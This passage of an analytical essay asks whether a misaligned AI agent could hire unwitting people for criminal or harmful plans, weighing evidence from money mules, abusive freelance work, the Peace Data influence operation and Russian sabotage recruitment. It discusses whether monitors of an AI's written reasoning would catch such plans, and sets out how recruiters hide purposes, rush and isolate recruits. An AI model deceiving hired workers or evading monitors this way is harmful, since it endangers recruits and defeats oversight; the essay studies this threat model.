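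### Whether the AI's own planning gives it away

A commenter on Krook's argument thought a well-meaning user was unlikely to lead a law-abiding developer's model into crime unless the model was drastically misaligned. The commenter argued that an AI system can hardly decide to keep its recruits ignorant without first reasoning about the goal that makes the deception necessary. The commenter did not discuss monitoring, but many AI systems write out their reasoning before they act. A developer who monitors that text might discover the plan before the system advertises for recruits, whereas police can rarely read a fraud gang's plans.

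Monitoring an AI system's written reasoning works only if the incriminating steps appear there and someone who would object is checking it. A criminal who runs an AI system on their own computer may be the only person who sees its reasoning. Even on a developer's own service, monitoring would have to detect the plan in time to stop it.

The AI may also never decide to deceive anyone. Krook agreed, in a reply to comments on *The threat of AI crimes are under appreciated*, that the usual case would involve a vague request. A user might ask an agent to increase the amount of bitcoin in an account, and the agent might choose a strategy that happens to be illegal. If it then hired people, it could leave out the purpose of each job because job advertisements often do. The listing for a cold Pepsi in Barcelona, for example, gave no reason for the errand. A monitor looking for signs of deception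 would find none, although it might still detect that the strategy was illegal.

### Tasks that do not involve moving money

Florêncio and Herley show that mules are scarce, but this scarcity may be specific to schemes that move stolen money. Thieves need mules because banks can trace and reverse payments, and each mule soon becomes unusable because the bank freezes the account and pursues the debt. Someone who photographs a building or collects a parcel doesn't need a bank account to receive stolen funds and takes on no debt, so if nothing goes wrong, they can do the same job again the next day.

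The reshipping study fits this reply. Recruits forwarded an average of five to fifteen parcels each, depending on the site, whereas most money mules make a single transfer. The reshipping recruits also seem to have stopped because payday was approaching, not because anyone had caught them. Florêncio and Herley themselves thought it was good news that hackers had turned from sport to profit. They reasoned that banks have had centuries of practice against fraud and that getting money out is much harder than "simply smashing things up". An AI system whose goal was damage rather than profit would not need to get money out, which is the main obstacle thieves face.

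It would still be hard to find people for some other tasks. Registering a company, as in Krook's pyramid scheme, can put a person's name on record, and a worker may hesitate to do that for a stranger. The reply also gives no reason to think helpers would be less dangerous as witnesses. Someone who delivers equipment to a building may learn more about a plan than someone who forwards a payment from home.

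Another of Krook's commenters pointed out that human criminals could already hire unsuspecting freelancers and that this had not become a huge problem. The commenter doubted that anyone could get much crime done this way without some of the workers finding out. Money muling is an obvious exception, but it involves many people repeating one simple task rather than carrying out different parts of a plan. The lack of other examples supports the view that recruits are a weakness. That support is weaker if examples are lacking mainly because most criminals want money, since a misaligned AI system might have other goals.

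## The view that money mules are a poor guide to AI hiring

The argument that AI systems could easily find unwitting helpers and the argument that such recruits would be a weakness both rely on evidence from money muling. Both could be wrong if AI hiring differs from muling in ways that matter. The analogy is good if the features the two share are the ones that produced the results seen in muling, and nothing about AI hiring would prevent the same results. Other similarities between muling and AI hiring don't make the analogy stronger.

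The comparison is therefore more useful for some predictions than for others. Most mules make only one transfer largely because their bank accounts are frozen, so the mule record is no guide to how often an AI agent could reuse somebody who runs errands. Unwitting mules fail to recognise the crime because the offer looks like a job, they need the money, and they see only their own part of the scheme. An AI agent can write a realistic job offer, aim it at people who need money and leave out the rest of the plan, so mules are a much better guide to whether its helpers would recognise a crime.

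AI hiring can also be compared to other practices. Mehta and Deshkumar, in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, liken RentAHuman to services that pay people to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs. They do describe one listing as textbook mule recruitment. It offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications.

### Six differences

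| Money mules | People whom an AI agent hires | Unwitting help for the AI is |
|---|---|---|
| The victim of the theft complains | An errand may have no victim | Easier to get |
| The money passes through regulated accounts | Most tasks leave no such record | Easier to get |
| Acquaintances recruit many of them | The AI is a stranger | Harder to get |
| Some know about the crime | Unwitting helpers don't know the purpose | Harder to get |
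| The employer is a front for criminals | The employer may openly be an AI | Unclear |
| The scheme is a crime | The aim may break no law | Easier to get |

When money disappears from a bank account, its owner has a reason to call the bank at once, and the bank has a reason to look for the mule. If an AI agent pays somebody to photograph a building for a planned attack, nobody has lost anything yet, so nobody has a reason to complain. Once the attack has victims, investigators can trace it back to the errands, but by then the AI system no longer needs the workers for that plan.

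Banks check who their customers are and watch for suspicious payments, and an errand avoids both. But workers want to be paid, and a payment can leave a record even if the task does not. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing* covers people whom Russia has hired to commit sabotage in Europe, usually for cryptocurrency. In one case, analysts traced payments of about $1,000 each to three saboteurs back to a single source. In another, a Canadian teenager paid about $600 in Bitcoin had to travel from Denmark to Poland to exchange it for cash. But investigators typically find the paymaster's digital wallet only after an arrest, so the lack of a bank account still helps the recruiter.

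Friends and other acquaintances recruit a large share of mules, and people may agree to a request from a friend that they would refuse from a stranger. An AI agent on a marketplace cannot draw on that trust. The total number of mules therefore overstates how many people would help it, and mules who answered fake job offers are a fairer comparison. An agent could partly overcome this lack of trust if the people it hired recruited their own friends.

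The total also includes mules who know what they are doing. Their cases show that people will commit crimes for pay, but they aren't evidence that people will help with a crime *unwittingly*.

The effect of an AI employer being open about being an AI is harder to predict. A mule recruiter has to invent a company, and a recruit who looks it up may find that it does not exist. An agent that says it is an agent does not need a fake company, and people may find its odd requests less suspicious. Others may refuse to work for software. One RentAHuman listing, written as if by the agent itself, offered $90 for the design of a robot shell and explained, "I need a body." It drew 31 applications, close to the marketplace's median of 29, though a single harmless design job is weak evidence. Workers also can't rely on the marketplace's labels to learn who is hiring, since it labelled the poster as human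 on 300 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected.

Finally, a misaligned AI system might pursue an aim that no law forbids, such as influence over a public debate. Police would then have nothing to investigate, and a worker who discovered the aim could carry on without risking prison. The AI might not need to deceive anyone, though it would still have a reason to if many people would object to the aim.

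These differences weaken both of the earlier views. The record of money mule cases probably overstates how many strangers will help without noticing anything wrong, because it includes people who trusted a friend or knew about the crime. It probably also overstates how quickly someone will discover the scheme, because most errands involve neither a robbed customer nor a bank.

### Freelancers who abuse websites

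Other schemes have hired strangers for work other than moving stolen money. In *Dirty Jobs*, Motoyama, McCoy and colleagues (2011) studied seven years of postings on Freelancer.com, a marketplace where workers bid for jobs. They classified a random sample of 2,000 jobs by hand and judged 29.2 per cent to be "dirty" work, such as creating email accounts in bulk, solving CAPTCHAs or flooding a site with advertisements. The largest group, nearly 10 per cent of the sample, was for writing articles designed to push a website up the search results. Many of the other dirty jobs broke a website's rules but not necessarily the law.

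The workers knew from the advertisements what the task was. One buyer wanted up to 2,000 phone-verified accounts a month on the classified-advertising site Craigslist. A bidder on another job promised to create every email account from a different US internet address to get around limits on how many accounts one person can open. The workers may not have known what the accounts were for. Motoyama and colleagues note that criminals use such accounts to advertise for money mules, among other things, so a freelancer could have helped a fraud gang recruit without knowing the gang existed. The researchers did not ask workers what they knew or suspected.

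Few of these workers specialised in abuse. People who had bid on at least one abusive job made 70 to 80 per cent of their other bids on ordinary work. The marketplace kept growing during the study, and so did demand for several kinds of abusive work. Demand for accounts fell in 2010, possibly because the site had begun to police them more strictly. The site cancelled one of the researchers' own test advertisements.

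An AI system might therefore be able to buy some rule-breaking work without a cover story, which would make help easier to get than the mule record suggests. But these workers may not have known what the fake accounts were for, and their willingness to create them is weak evidence about what they would do if a task had an obvious victim.

### Journalists who wrote for Peace Data

Peace Data presented itself in 2020 as a non-profit news site, but Facebook traced it to people linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency, the "troll farm" that had run influence operations during the 2016 US election. Its editors were invented and their photographs AI-generated. *How Journalists Become an Unwitting Cog in the Influence Machine* (Wanless and Walters, 2020) reports that these fake editors approached writers on Facebook, LinkedIn and the freelance site Guru, and offered up to $250 an article. More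 than 20 journalists wrote for them. One had just lost a hospitality job because of the pandemic and hoped a column would be his break.

Laura Walters, who co-wrote that analysis, was one of the recruits. Her Peace Data article about Chinese political influence in New Zealand mentioned Russia's interference in 2016. According to DispatchLIVE's *Duped by Russia, freelance writers ensnared in disinformation campaign* (2020), a Reuters report, the site's "communications manager" replied to her, marvelling at how totalitarian countries meddle in democracies.

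All the writers Reuters contacted said they had not known about the Russian backing. Their word alone would be weak evidence, because they had careers to protect. But a writer who knew Russia was paying would have had little reason to bring up Russian interference. *IRA Again*, a report on the network by Nimmo, François and colleagues for the analysis company Graphika, also found no sign that the freelancers were anything but sincere. There had been warning signs, though. The editors had new and nearly empty social media profiles, contacted people out of the blue, and pressed some writers to change an article's angle.

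The scheme ended on 1 September 2020, when Facebook, acting on a tip from the FBI, announced that it had removed 13 accounts and two pages. By then Peace Data had published more than 500 articles in English, some copied from other sites. They had little effect. Of 323 articles that Wanless and Walters checked, 96 per cent had fewer than 100 shares. Nimmo and colleagues point out that hiring real writers let the operation avoid its usual language mistakes but also created "a pool of witnesses". Several of the writers spoke out, to Reuters or in print, after Facebook exposed the site. Within weeks Facebook found a similar Russian-backed operation trying to hire contributors.

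Peace Data is a closer match than money muling for an AI system that hides a harmful aim behind ordinary work. Writing an article is lawful, nobody had lost any money, and the recruits were dealing with strangers. The case suggests that unwitting help is easy to get for this kind of task, but that getting it does not guarantee the plan will work.

### People recruited for sabotage

Since 2022 Russian intelligence services have hired people across Europe, often through messaging apps such as Telegram, to commit arson and vandalism, watch supply routes and plant bombs. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in the Netherlands, counts 151 incidents and 172 perpetrators up to February 2026. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators had no formal link to Russian intelligence, and nearly all of them wanted the money. Recruiters often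 began with a simple task for a very small sum, then offered more money for a more serious one.

Someone paid to set fire to a warehouse knows that it is arson but may not know who is paying. ICCT found that recruits aged 21 or under often didn't know who the real client was, but all but one of the 26 recruits with clear pro-Kremlin views knew they were working for Russian intelligence.

Recruiting through intermediaries can also separate people from the client. *First case under the National Security Act 2023 concludes*, by the barristers' chambers 6KBW, describes how the Wagner Group, a Russian private military organisation, recruited Dylan Earl. Earl enlisted Jake Reeves, who found three others to burn down a London warehouse that held supplies for Ukraine. A judge sentenced Earl and five other men in October 2025. She found that the attack had a terrorist connection whether or not they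 knew it, The Independent reported.

Recruiters can hide the purpose of a delivery more easily than the purpose of setting a fire. New Lines Magazine's *Russia's New Weapon* describes a 42-year-old Ukrainian mother whose Telegram contact told her she was carrying a large amount of money. The package was a bomb, which Russian intelligence set off remotely when she reached the target. A group of teenagers had built it on instructions from Russian handlers. The work was divided as in the plans Krook describes, but the teenagers could hardly have thought that their part was innocent.

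Other Ukrainian recruits were not deceived about the task. The Irish Times' *Russia grooms Ukrainian teens as spies, saboteurs and unwitting suicide bombers* (2025) reports that a recruiter approached one person through a Telegram channel for job advertisements, then sent her instructions for making a bomb. According to the authorities, she planted it in an e-scooter and it killed a soldier. A teenager in BBC's *Ukrainian teen saboteurs recruited on Telegram to attack their own country* also knew he was planting a bomb, for which he was promised $2,000. Someone recruited through a job advertisement may therefore know what the task is.

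Ukraine's security service had arrested more than 700 people for such acts in about 18 months, according to The Kyiv Independent, and roughly a quarter were under 18. Some of the teenagers thought they were playing a game or delivering harmless packages, and handlers blackmailed some of those who realised the truth. Nobody has published a count of how many were unwitting, and people facing terrorism charges have an obvious reason to claim they didn't know.

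Many recruits went to prison, some died, and others never received the promised money. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Lithuania got a used car instead of €10,000, according to RUSI. The campaign has continued. An earlier version of the ICCT count, reported by DW, listed 110 acts up to July 2025, 89 carried out and 21 foiled. Intelligence services do not disclose every plot they stop, so the true share of failures is probably higher.

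These recruits also lasted longer than most money mules. Schuurman (2026), in *Mapping Russia’s covert low-level agent networks in Europe*, studied 145 of them and found that more than a third had taken part in several operations. The test of the analogy would predict this, since no bank was freezing their accounts. But such figures cover only identified recruits, so they would miss someone who photographed a depot for a stranger, never learned why and never came to the attention of the police.

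### How people judge a job offer

One reply is that the analogy, though imperfect, can still be a guide to how people judge a job offer, which both cases involve. When Linda accepted her translation job, no victim had complained and no bank had examined a payment. She had only the offer to judge, as does someone who applies for an AI agent's errand. The missing victim and bank records matter mainly after the person has accepted, and mules recruited by a friend never had to judge a job advertisement.

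The Peace Data case strengthens this reply. Its writers, like Linda and Josh, needed work, got an offer from an organisation that looked plausible, and went ahead despite warning signs. Fraud gangs and a Russian influence operation wanted different things from their recruits, yet similar offers deceived both groups. This makes it more likely that the job offer explains why people were deceived, rather than something peculiar to bank fraud.

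The sabotage cases suggest that the reply applies only to plans in which the tasks given to people appear lawful. A job offer can hide who the client is or what a parcel contains, but it cannot make setting fire to a lorry look like ordinary work.

It also doesn't show how many people would accept. Peace Data's 20 or so writers might have been most of the people it approached or a tiny fraction of them. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, Indrek Kannik, who directs an Estonian security institute, called the mass recruitment of saboteurs over social media "trash fishing" and said it had very low success rates but minimal costs. An AI agent that can write to thousands of people cheaply could find a helper even if almost everyone ignored it, although each message would give someone a chance to report it.

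## How many recruits fail to see the crime, and why

An AI agent that writes to thousands of strangers may find a few who agree to help, but they are unwitting only if they don't see what they are helping with. In a study the Home Office published in July 2026, Jeffreson and colleagues questioned UK mules directly, which few researchers had done before. The researchers explain much about why people miss the crime, but could not establish how many do.

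### Who took part in the Home Office study

The research company Ipsos used an online survey to look for money mules. Its contractor emailed 150,000 members of a survey panel and advertised on social media. People who replied first saw a list of seven ways to make money and said which they would consider or had considered. Three described money muling without naming it: moving money for someone they knew in return for a fee, taking a work-from-home job that required only a UK bank account, and giving an organisation access to their account in return for £500 plus commission. The others included ordinary options such as investing in shares. Only people who chose at least one of the three muling options could take the full survey.

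Between December 2024 and May 2025, 208 people completed it. Of these, 99 said that in the past five years they had moved someone else's money through their own account, or had let others use their account or bank card for payment. Many had done so in more than one way, and the researchers recorded 251 separate activities.

| Result | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know what "money muling" meant | 53% | 208 respondents |
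| A friend, relative or partner made the request | 80% | 251 activities |
| The mule first heard of it through an online advertisement | 9% | 251 activities |
| The activity happened only once | 36% | 251 activities |

The 53 per cent includes people who had never acted as mules, so it is not the share of mules who didn't know the term. It also doesn't measure ignorance of the crime, because someone can know that it is wrong to lend a bank account to a gang without having heard of money muling.

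Friends made 51 per cent of the requests, relatives 15 per cent and romantic partners 14 per cent. The mule knew some of these friends and partners only online, so a fraudster who had spent weeks posing as one would count. Acquaintances made another 10 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent came from people the mule had not known beforehand, presumably including most fake employers. Fake jobs therefore seem to account for a small minority of the activities. Online advertisements started 9 per cent of the activities, but this figure doesn't measure fake jobs directly, because fake job offers also arrive by email and text message, the two most common channels in the survey.

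Jeffreson and colleagues also interviewed nine former mules and eleven professionals (four from law enforcement, five from support organisations and two from banks). Five of the nine mules had helped a friend, colleague or partner, and a sixth, Harry, had replied to a rapper he followed on Snapchat. The other three thought they had found work. Linda had answered an advertisement for a translator, Josh had answered one for a product distributor, and Kathryn had received a WhatsApp message about what she took to be a digital marketing job.

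### Why the share of unwitting mules is unknown

All nine interviewees were unwitting, but this doesn't mean that most mules are. Of 159 possible interviewees, 73 responded, 41 had a screening call and 12 were eligible. The rules excluded anyone still moving money or facing prosecution, and such people may be more likely to have known what they were doing. Instead of being paid, interviewees had £30 donated to charity. This suited people who wanted to warn others, but 13 of the 73 declined because there was nothing in it for them. A mule who knew about the crime also had a reason not to discuss it with researchers working for the Home Office.

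Nine people would be too few even if the researchers had picked them at random. If 72 per cent of all mules were unwitting, a random sample of nine would all be unwitting about one time in twenty (0.72⁹ ≈ 0.05). Finding nine unwitting mules out of nine is therefore compatible with more than a quarter of all mules knowing or suspecting the truth, and the non-random selection makes the uncertainty much larger.

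The survey cannot show how many recruits fail to see the crime. None of the five questions used to identify mules mentions crime. One covers moving money as a favour to a friend for no benefit, and 66 of the 208 respondents said they had done this, though some of them may have moved honest money. Others may have confused muling with being defrauded, as six of the 41 people on the screening calls had. Screening for willingness could also distort the results, because it excluded anyone who would refuse all three openly described offers, including people who could have been deceived only by a convincing fake job.

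Fear of prosecution affects what people admit. In its *Ipsos Financial Crime Survey Survey Information Sheet* (2024), Ipsos UK told respondents that the government had commissioned the research and that it concerned a type of financial crime, and promised them confidentiality. A complicit mule might still have kept quiet, and one with a guilty conscience might have preferred to remember being deceived. Even estimates of how many people have been mules vary widely. In an anonymous University of Surrey survey of 1,000 UK adults, 13 per cent of those aged 18 to 40 had taken part in money muling. Bekkers, Van Houten and colleagues questioned young people in the Netherlands for *Money Mules and Cybercrime Involvement Mechanisms*, and fewer than 1 per cent admitted it. The two countries may differ, but the gap is so wide that the way the researchers asked probably explains part of it.

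Financial profiles of known mules help explain who needs the money, but they don't show what those people believed they were doing. Kingston, Cooper and colleagues wrote a 2024 report that combined work by the University of Central Lancashire, the fraud-prevention company We Fight Fraud and the credit agency Experian. Experian supplied the profiles of 72,000 people whom UK firms had identified as mules over six years. Almost two-thirds were in the poorest 30% of the population by income, and more than half had poor or very poor credit records.

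The same report includes interviews with six former mules, and Kingston and colleagues conclude that it is often difficult to know how much a mule understands. One of the six, Jamie, started at 15 and said he committed fraud out of greed, mentioning Rolexes and strip clubs. Kingston and colleagues argue that he did not fully understand the consequences for himself or others, even though he sounds like a witting mule. They recommend treating mules as victims. In the foreword, however, Andy McDonald, a former head of the Metropolitan Police fraud squad, writes that many of today's mules are more aware that they are involved in crime but consider it fairly minor.

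Banks may be best placed to count unwitting mules. Bank staff told Jeffreson and colleagues that unwitting mules tend to answer an investigator's questions and send screenshots of their conversations with the recruiter, whereas mules they presume to be witting ignore the bank or keep changing their story. Messages from before the first transfer would be much better evidence of what a mule knew than the mule's later account. But silence doesn't reliably indicate guilt. Harry was too ashamed to tell anyone when his bank closed his account, and Rich, one of the Lancashire interviewees, hid the letters in his bed because he was afraid his father would see them.

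### Whether people recognise the job as illegal

In March 2024 Ipsos asked 2,233 people in the UK, aged 16 to 75, to classify three invented cases as legal or illegal. Jeffreson and colleagues report the results.

| Case | Illegal | Legal | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman gives an organisation access to her bank account for £5,000 plus commission | 37% | 36% | 27% |
| A woman gets a job as a "money transfer agent" and opens a personal account for her employer's transactions | 41% | 30% | 28% |
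| A man passes on money for someone he has met online | 61% | 22% | 17% |

Only 18 per cent recognised all three as illegal. The figure was 12 per cent among people aged 16 to 24 and 27 per cent among those aged 55 to 75.

The money transfer agent is the closest of the three to a fake job. The description doesn't mention stolen money, so people who called the job legal had missed a warning sign, the personal account, as a real applicant might, rather than excused a crime they could see. The poll probably overstates how many applicants would notice the sign, because a question about legality prompts people to look for something wrong and a job advertisement does not. But a real applicant can look up the company or ask somebody.

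An older experiment suggests that the prompt matters. *Money Mule Recruitment among University Students in Malaysia* (Vedamanikam and Chethiyar, 2020) describes a test that Santander ran in the UK in 2018. The bank invented a company called MoneySpark and showed 2,000 adults an advertisement for a "Financial Transaction Control Analyst". About 32 per cent were interested in applying, and only 15 per cent realised that the job was money muling. That 15 per cent is far below the 41 per cent in the poll, though the two results aren't strictly comparable because the advertisement and the questions differed.

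Asking people whether muling is illegal also mixes up several kinds of ignorance. A mule may not know that the money is stolen, may know it is stolen but not that moving it is an offence, or may know both but not expect to be punished. *Fraud Behaviours 2025*, a survey by the UK's fraud-prevention service Cifas, found that 36 per cent of adults knew for sure that money muling was illegal, while 22 per cent thought it was legal or were unsure. Luuk Bekkers, who studies Dutch mules, told VU Amsterdam that many don't realise they will be held accountable. Ignorance of where the money comes from is what matters for a comparison with AI hiring, because someone who knows that a job serves a crime is not an unwitting helper, even if they have the law wrong.

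### Why the job looks real

Applicants tend to research the job rather than the employer. Linda looked up online what contractors do and how clients pay them, but not whether the company was genuine. Jeffreson and colleagues found the same pattern among people who had answered false advertisements, who often explained that they had never done similar work and did not know what to expect. Such an applicant cannot tell that a contract sent by email is normal but a 3 per cent commission on other people's payments is strange.

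Checking the employer does not always help. Kathryn looked at the company's website, which displayed certificates and credentials. She had already lost her money when she found a notice warning that fraudsters were using the company's name. A bank employee told the researchers that schemes have become harder to spot even for careful people, and thought this might be why the bank was identifying more unwitting mules.

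The hiring process creates trust. One interviewee took a job interview and a formal offer letter as proof that the opportunity was genuine. Kathryn had to complete a trial task and then rose through a series of membership levels. She bought products on the company's website with money it had paid into a cryptocurrency account in her name, and believed firms generated online reviews this way. Her purchases grew with each promotion, from £10 or £20 at first to more than £1,000. Because the company described this as progress in a job, the growing sums looked like a sign that she was doing well.

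Financial need makes people less careful. Josh said he would normally have looked into a job more closely, but after a long time out of work he took anything that came his way. In the survey, 51 per cent of mules had suffered severe financial stress in the past five years, compared with 34 per cent of people who were willing to act as mules but had not done so. For job loss, the figures were 41 and 32 per cent. Muling may have caused some of this stress, since the question covered the whole five years. Need also does not explain every case. Andrea, a legal adviser with a stable life, passed £300,000 through her account for a colleague and turned down the payment he offered.

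Recruiters use speed to prevent second thoughts. Several interviewees made their first transfer within hours or days of agreeing, while the recruiter called or messaged them constantly. One said there had been "no chance for me to sit back and think about things". Linda and Kathryn had plenty of time to think, but the small sums kept them from having second thoughts. Linda's payments seemed about right for the articles she was translating, and she said they made her feel relaxed. An unwitting recruit may therefore miss the crime because they are rushed or because nothing seems suspicious.

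### Doubts that people set aside

Many mules do notice something. Some of the people Jeffreson and colleagues interviewed had a gut feeling that things weren't right but carried on. Kathryn's bank warned her about her investment, which confused her because she thought she had a job, not an investment. Her recruiter then added her to a WhatsApp group of supposed employees, who told her they had been doing the work for years. She borrowed £40,000 from a bank, put it into the scheme and could not get it back. Her bank was right that she was in danger, but it had described a different fraud, so she could dismiss the warning as a mistake.

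Adam, one of the Lancashire interviewees, lived in a damp caravan and needed about £500 to pay for his car. He contacted a man whose social media posts advertised ways to make money quickly. The man told him there was "a job waiting" and introduced him to somebody else, who phoned every day at the same time. When Adam asked where the money came from, the recruiter said that it arrived from offshore accounts and that people were needed to distribute it. Asking made Adam feel safer, because the recruiter always had an answer. He told Kingston and colleagues that he "didn't believe it was laundering as such", but also that the red flags had been there.

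Vedamanikam and Chethiyar describe a 57-year-old man in Japan, out of work since the previous year, who was promised 500,000 yen during his probation and 700,000 yen after it. His first task was a survey of the food market. Then his supposed boss had him withdraw money that came into his account and send it abroad within 48 hours. He had doubts about all four transfers he made, but he wanted the monthly income and continued until the police arrested him.

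The Japanese man was probably a witting mule by the FBI's definition. Adam is harder to classify because he voiced his suspicion and then accepted an explanation. Whether unwitting help looks common or rare depends on how people like him are counted. The recruiter got the account either way, so the distinction matters more for prevention. A person with doubts can still respond to a warning, while someone who suspects nothing may not see that it applies to them.

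### How many people answer a recruiter

For *Understanding cybercrime involvement* (2022), Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt ran Instagram advertisements to find out how many young people would respond to a mule recruiter. They targeted users aged 18 to 25 in six Dutch municipalities and randomly assigned postcodes to different versions. Every advertisement began "Earn money with your bankcard? Click here!" and ended with one of three sentences based on the methods of real recruiters. Half the groups saw the advertisement in their main feed and half in Stories, where posts disappear after a day. Anyone who clicked reached a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign.

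The researchers ran two 19-day campaigns. In December 2021 they set Instagram to show the advertisement to as many people as possible, once each. In February 2022 they set it to get as many clicks as possible, with no limit on how often each person saw the advertisement.

| Last sentence of the advertisement | Clicked, first campaign | Clicked, second campaign |
|---|---|---|
| "You will soon have a few thousand !!" | 0.30% | 2.36% |
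| "It is completely legal !!" | 0.27% | 2.14% |
| "Others did it before you !!" | 0.16% | 1.63% |
| All three | 0.25% | 2.04% |

In the first campaign, 136 of 55,160 users clicked on the advertisement, and in the second, 770 of 37,803 did. Part of the increase came from users in the second campaign seeing the advertisement about four times each. The rate per view only doubled, from 0.24 to 0.48 per cent. The rest of the increase may reflect Instagram's software learning whom to show the advertisement to. Bekkers and colleagues note that a real recruiter also asks people more than once.

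These rates are low, but clicks were cheap. The second campaign cost €4,583, or about €6 a click. If one in ten of the people who clicked went on to hand over a bank card, which is only a guess, a recruiter would pay about €60 per mule. The real proportion is unknown because the experiment ended at the click and the researchers did not know why people had clicked. Some may have been curious, or wanted to see what the swindle was.

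We also learn little from the study by Bekkers and colleagues about people who fail to see a crime. Employers don't normally promise that a job is completely legal, so that sentence hints that it might not be. Bekkers and colleagues think the sentence worked because young people know little about muling, but it could equally have given people who had doubts an excuse to ignore them. The Santander test is closer to a fake job offer, and 32 per cent of people showed interest, compared with 2 per cent in the Bekkers study, though saying that a job sounds interesting takes less effort than applying for it.

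Kingston and colleagues recruited students to send mule-recruitment messages to 30 fellow university students, and 20 submitted their information. The recipients then watched *Crooks on Campus*, We Fight Fraud's crime drama about money mules. When the messages came again, only two submitted anything, and some students tried to talk one of the senders out of it.

Two-thirds is a striking result, especially since 95 per cent of the students surveyed at the film's first screening had said they would refuse such an approach from a social media contact. But the messages seem to have come from people the students knew, and one of the two who responded again said she wasn't suspicious of her friends. The result therefore fits the finding that friends and relatives make most requests to mules, and it is weaker evidence about how students respond to strangers. The fall from 20 to two is hard to attribute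 to the film alone, because there was no comparison group that didn't see it and the students had already been through the exercise once.

### How mules stop

Some mules stop because the recruiter has finished with them. Claire made two or three transfers of about £15,000 for a friend of a friend, keeping £2,000 each time, and Suzanne made one of £2,000 and kept £500. Nobody contacted either of them again about moving money, and neither suffered any consequences. In the survey, 30 per cent of mules said nothing had happened to them as a result. Such people may never learn what they took part in. Others stop when the bank or the police freeze their account.

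Mules who stop on their own usually do so because the job doesn't match its description. Josh expected stock to distribute but received only money. Kathryn could not withdraw the money she had borrowed and put in. Another interviewee saw from their bank balance that the promised payment was missing and immediately concluded that it was a scam. They didn't need to know anything about money laundering to notice these problems, because the recruiter had broken a promise they could check.

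Talking to someone outside the scheme then helped recruits who had doubts decide what to do. Josh consulted his parents while he was still in contact with the recruiters. Another interviewee told their partner about their worries, and the partner urged them to call the bank. Linda talked to her husband before they looked for help. All three were already suspicious, and their families confirmed the suspicion. Jeffreson and colleagues did not find that friends and family routinely spotted the fraud first, and a mule with no doubts has little reason to mention what seems like ordinary work.

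This makes isolation useful to a recruiter. In the survey, 58 per cent of mules had experienced loneliness or isolation in the past five years, compared with 47 per cent of people who were willing to become mules but had not. According to a support organisation, shame also keeps people quiet because they expect their family to ask how they could have fallen for it. Kathryn did discuss her doubts, but with the "employees" her recruiter had supplied. Talking helped Josh because he got a second opinion from people the recruiter did not control.

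All three of the interviewees who thought they had a job went to the authorities once they understood what was happening, though this was not easy. Linda could not reach her bank in the evening, and the next day Citizens Advice sent her to ACAS, an employment advisory service, which sent her to Action Fraud. Josh called the police, who told him to return the money. Kathryn called Action Fraud and then the police, who declined to investigate because the suspects were foreign. People who volunteer for interviews about muling are probably more inclined than most to report it, so these three cases are weak evidence of the usual reporting rate.

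### What the evidence means for the three views

Linda's case supports the view that an ordinary job offer is enough. Her claim not to have known is more credible because she reported herself to her bank and lost the use of her account for a time. A mule who had understood the job from the start would have had little reason to do that. The Santander test and the poll also suggest that most people do not recognize a mule's job when they read a description of it.

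But the same cases also show that people who accept a job may not go on to do the work. Josh accepted the job but never sent the money. Linda worked for six days. Only Kathryn carried on for long, and she needed promotions, a group of fake colleagues and an early successful withdrawal to keep her going. The prediction was that a large share of people recruited through fake jobs would still be unaware of the crime at their first transfer. Nobody has measured that share, and three cases are too few to estimate it.

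Josh and Linda support the view that recruits are the weakest part of a scheme, since both turned against the scheme within days and contacted the authorities. Their recruiters couldn't stop them from asking a parent or a husband. Claire and Suzanne are evidence against that view. They did everything the recruiter asked and noticed nothing that made them stop, so they had nothing to report. In the formula for the risk that a helper exposes a plan, they failed at the first step, noticing, while Kathryn's report failed at the last, getting someone to act.

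An AI agent's errands might make fewer people suspicious. Josh became suspicious because his job was to distribute goods and there were no goods. Someone who agrees to photograph a building, photographs it and gets paid has done exactly the job advertised. They would not see the mismatch that most often leads mules to leave on their own, unless the agent failed to pay or the tasks became stranger.

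The survey supports the view that mules are a poor guide to how AI systems might enlist helpers, because most requests came from people the mules knew and only about one in ten came from strangers. Totals of money mules are therefore mostly evidence about trust between people who already have some connection. The reasons Linda, Josh and Kathryn missed the crime apply more readily to AI systems. They concentrated on the role, trusted a professional-looking process and needed the income, and none of that depends on the employer being a fraud gang or the task being a bank transfer. Some of the online friends in the survey may also have been fraudsters whom the mule had met only in messages. If so, an AI system that can hold a conversation for several weeks could gain the same kind of trust before asking for anything.

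## Whether police and bank measures reduce mule recruitment

When a bank freezes a mule's account, the recruiter can look for someone else, so recruitment need not fall.

Recruitment could even rise when banks block more transfers. Suppose a gang wants to complete 100 payouts and uses each mule once. It needs 100 mules if banks block no transfers, 200 if they block half, and 500 if they block four in five. Recruitment falls only when so many transfers fail that the gang cuts back or gives up. If finding a mule cost a hypothetical $500 and each completed transfer brought in $8,100, as in Florêncio and Herley's example, recruiting would pay for itself as long as at least about one mule in 16 succeeded.

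Police can also reduce recruitment by arresting recruiters, and campaigns can reduce it by persuading people to turn the job down. The number of mules caught is a poor measure of the success of any of these efforts, because it can go up whether recruitment is growing or shrinking.

### How the European Money Mule Action works

The largest international operation against mules is the European Money Mule Action, or EMMA. The EU police agency Europol set it up in 2016 with Eurojust, which helps prosecutors work across borders, and the European Banking Federation. According to Europol's *European Money Mule Action leads to 1 803 arrests* (2021), banks report suspicious payments to the police in their own country, and the police can ask banks for information on possible mules. The police then decide in each case whether to, for example, interview the account holder, search a home or make an arrest.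 Europol's analysts compare cases from different countries to try to connect the mules to the network behind them.

| Year | Length of operation | Banks and other firms | Mules | Recruiters | Arrests | Mules per recruiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | One week | 257 | 766 | 59 | 159 | 13 |
| 2020 | Three months | Over 500 | 4,031 | 227 | 422 | 18 |
| 2021 | 11 weeks | About 400 | 18,351 | 324 | 1,803 | 57 |
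| 2022 | 11 weeks | About 1,800 | 8,755 | 222 | 2,469 | 39 |
| 2023 | Phases in June, October and November | About 2,822 | 10,759 | 474 | 1,013 | 23 |

Europol does not seem to have published results for a later edition.

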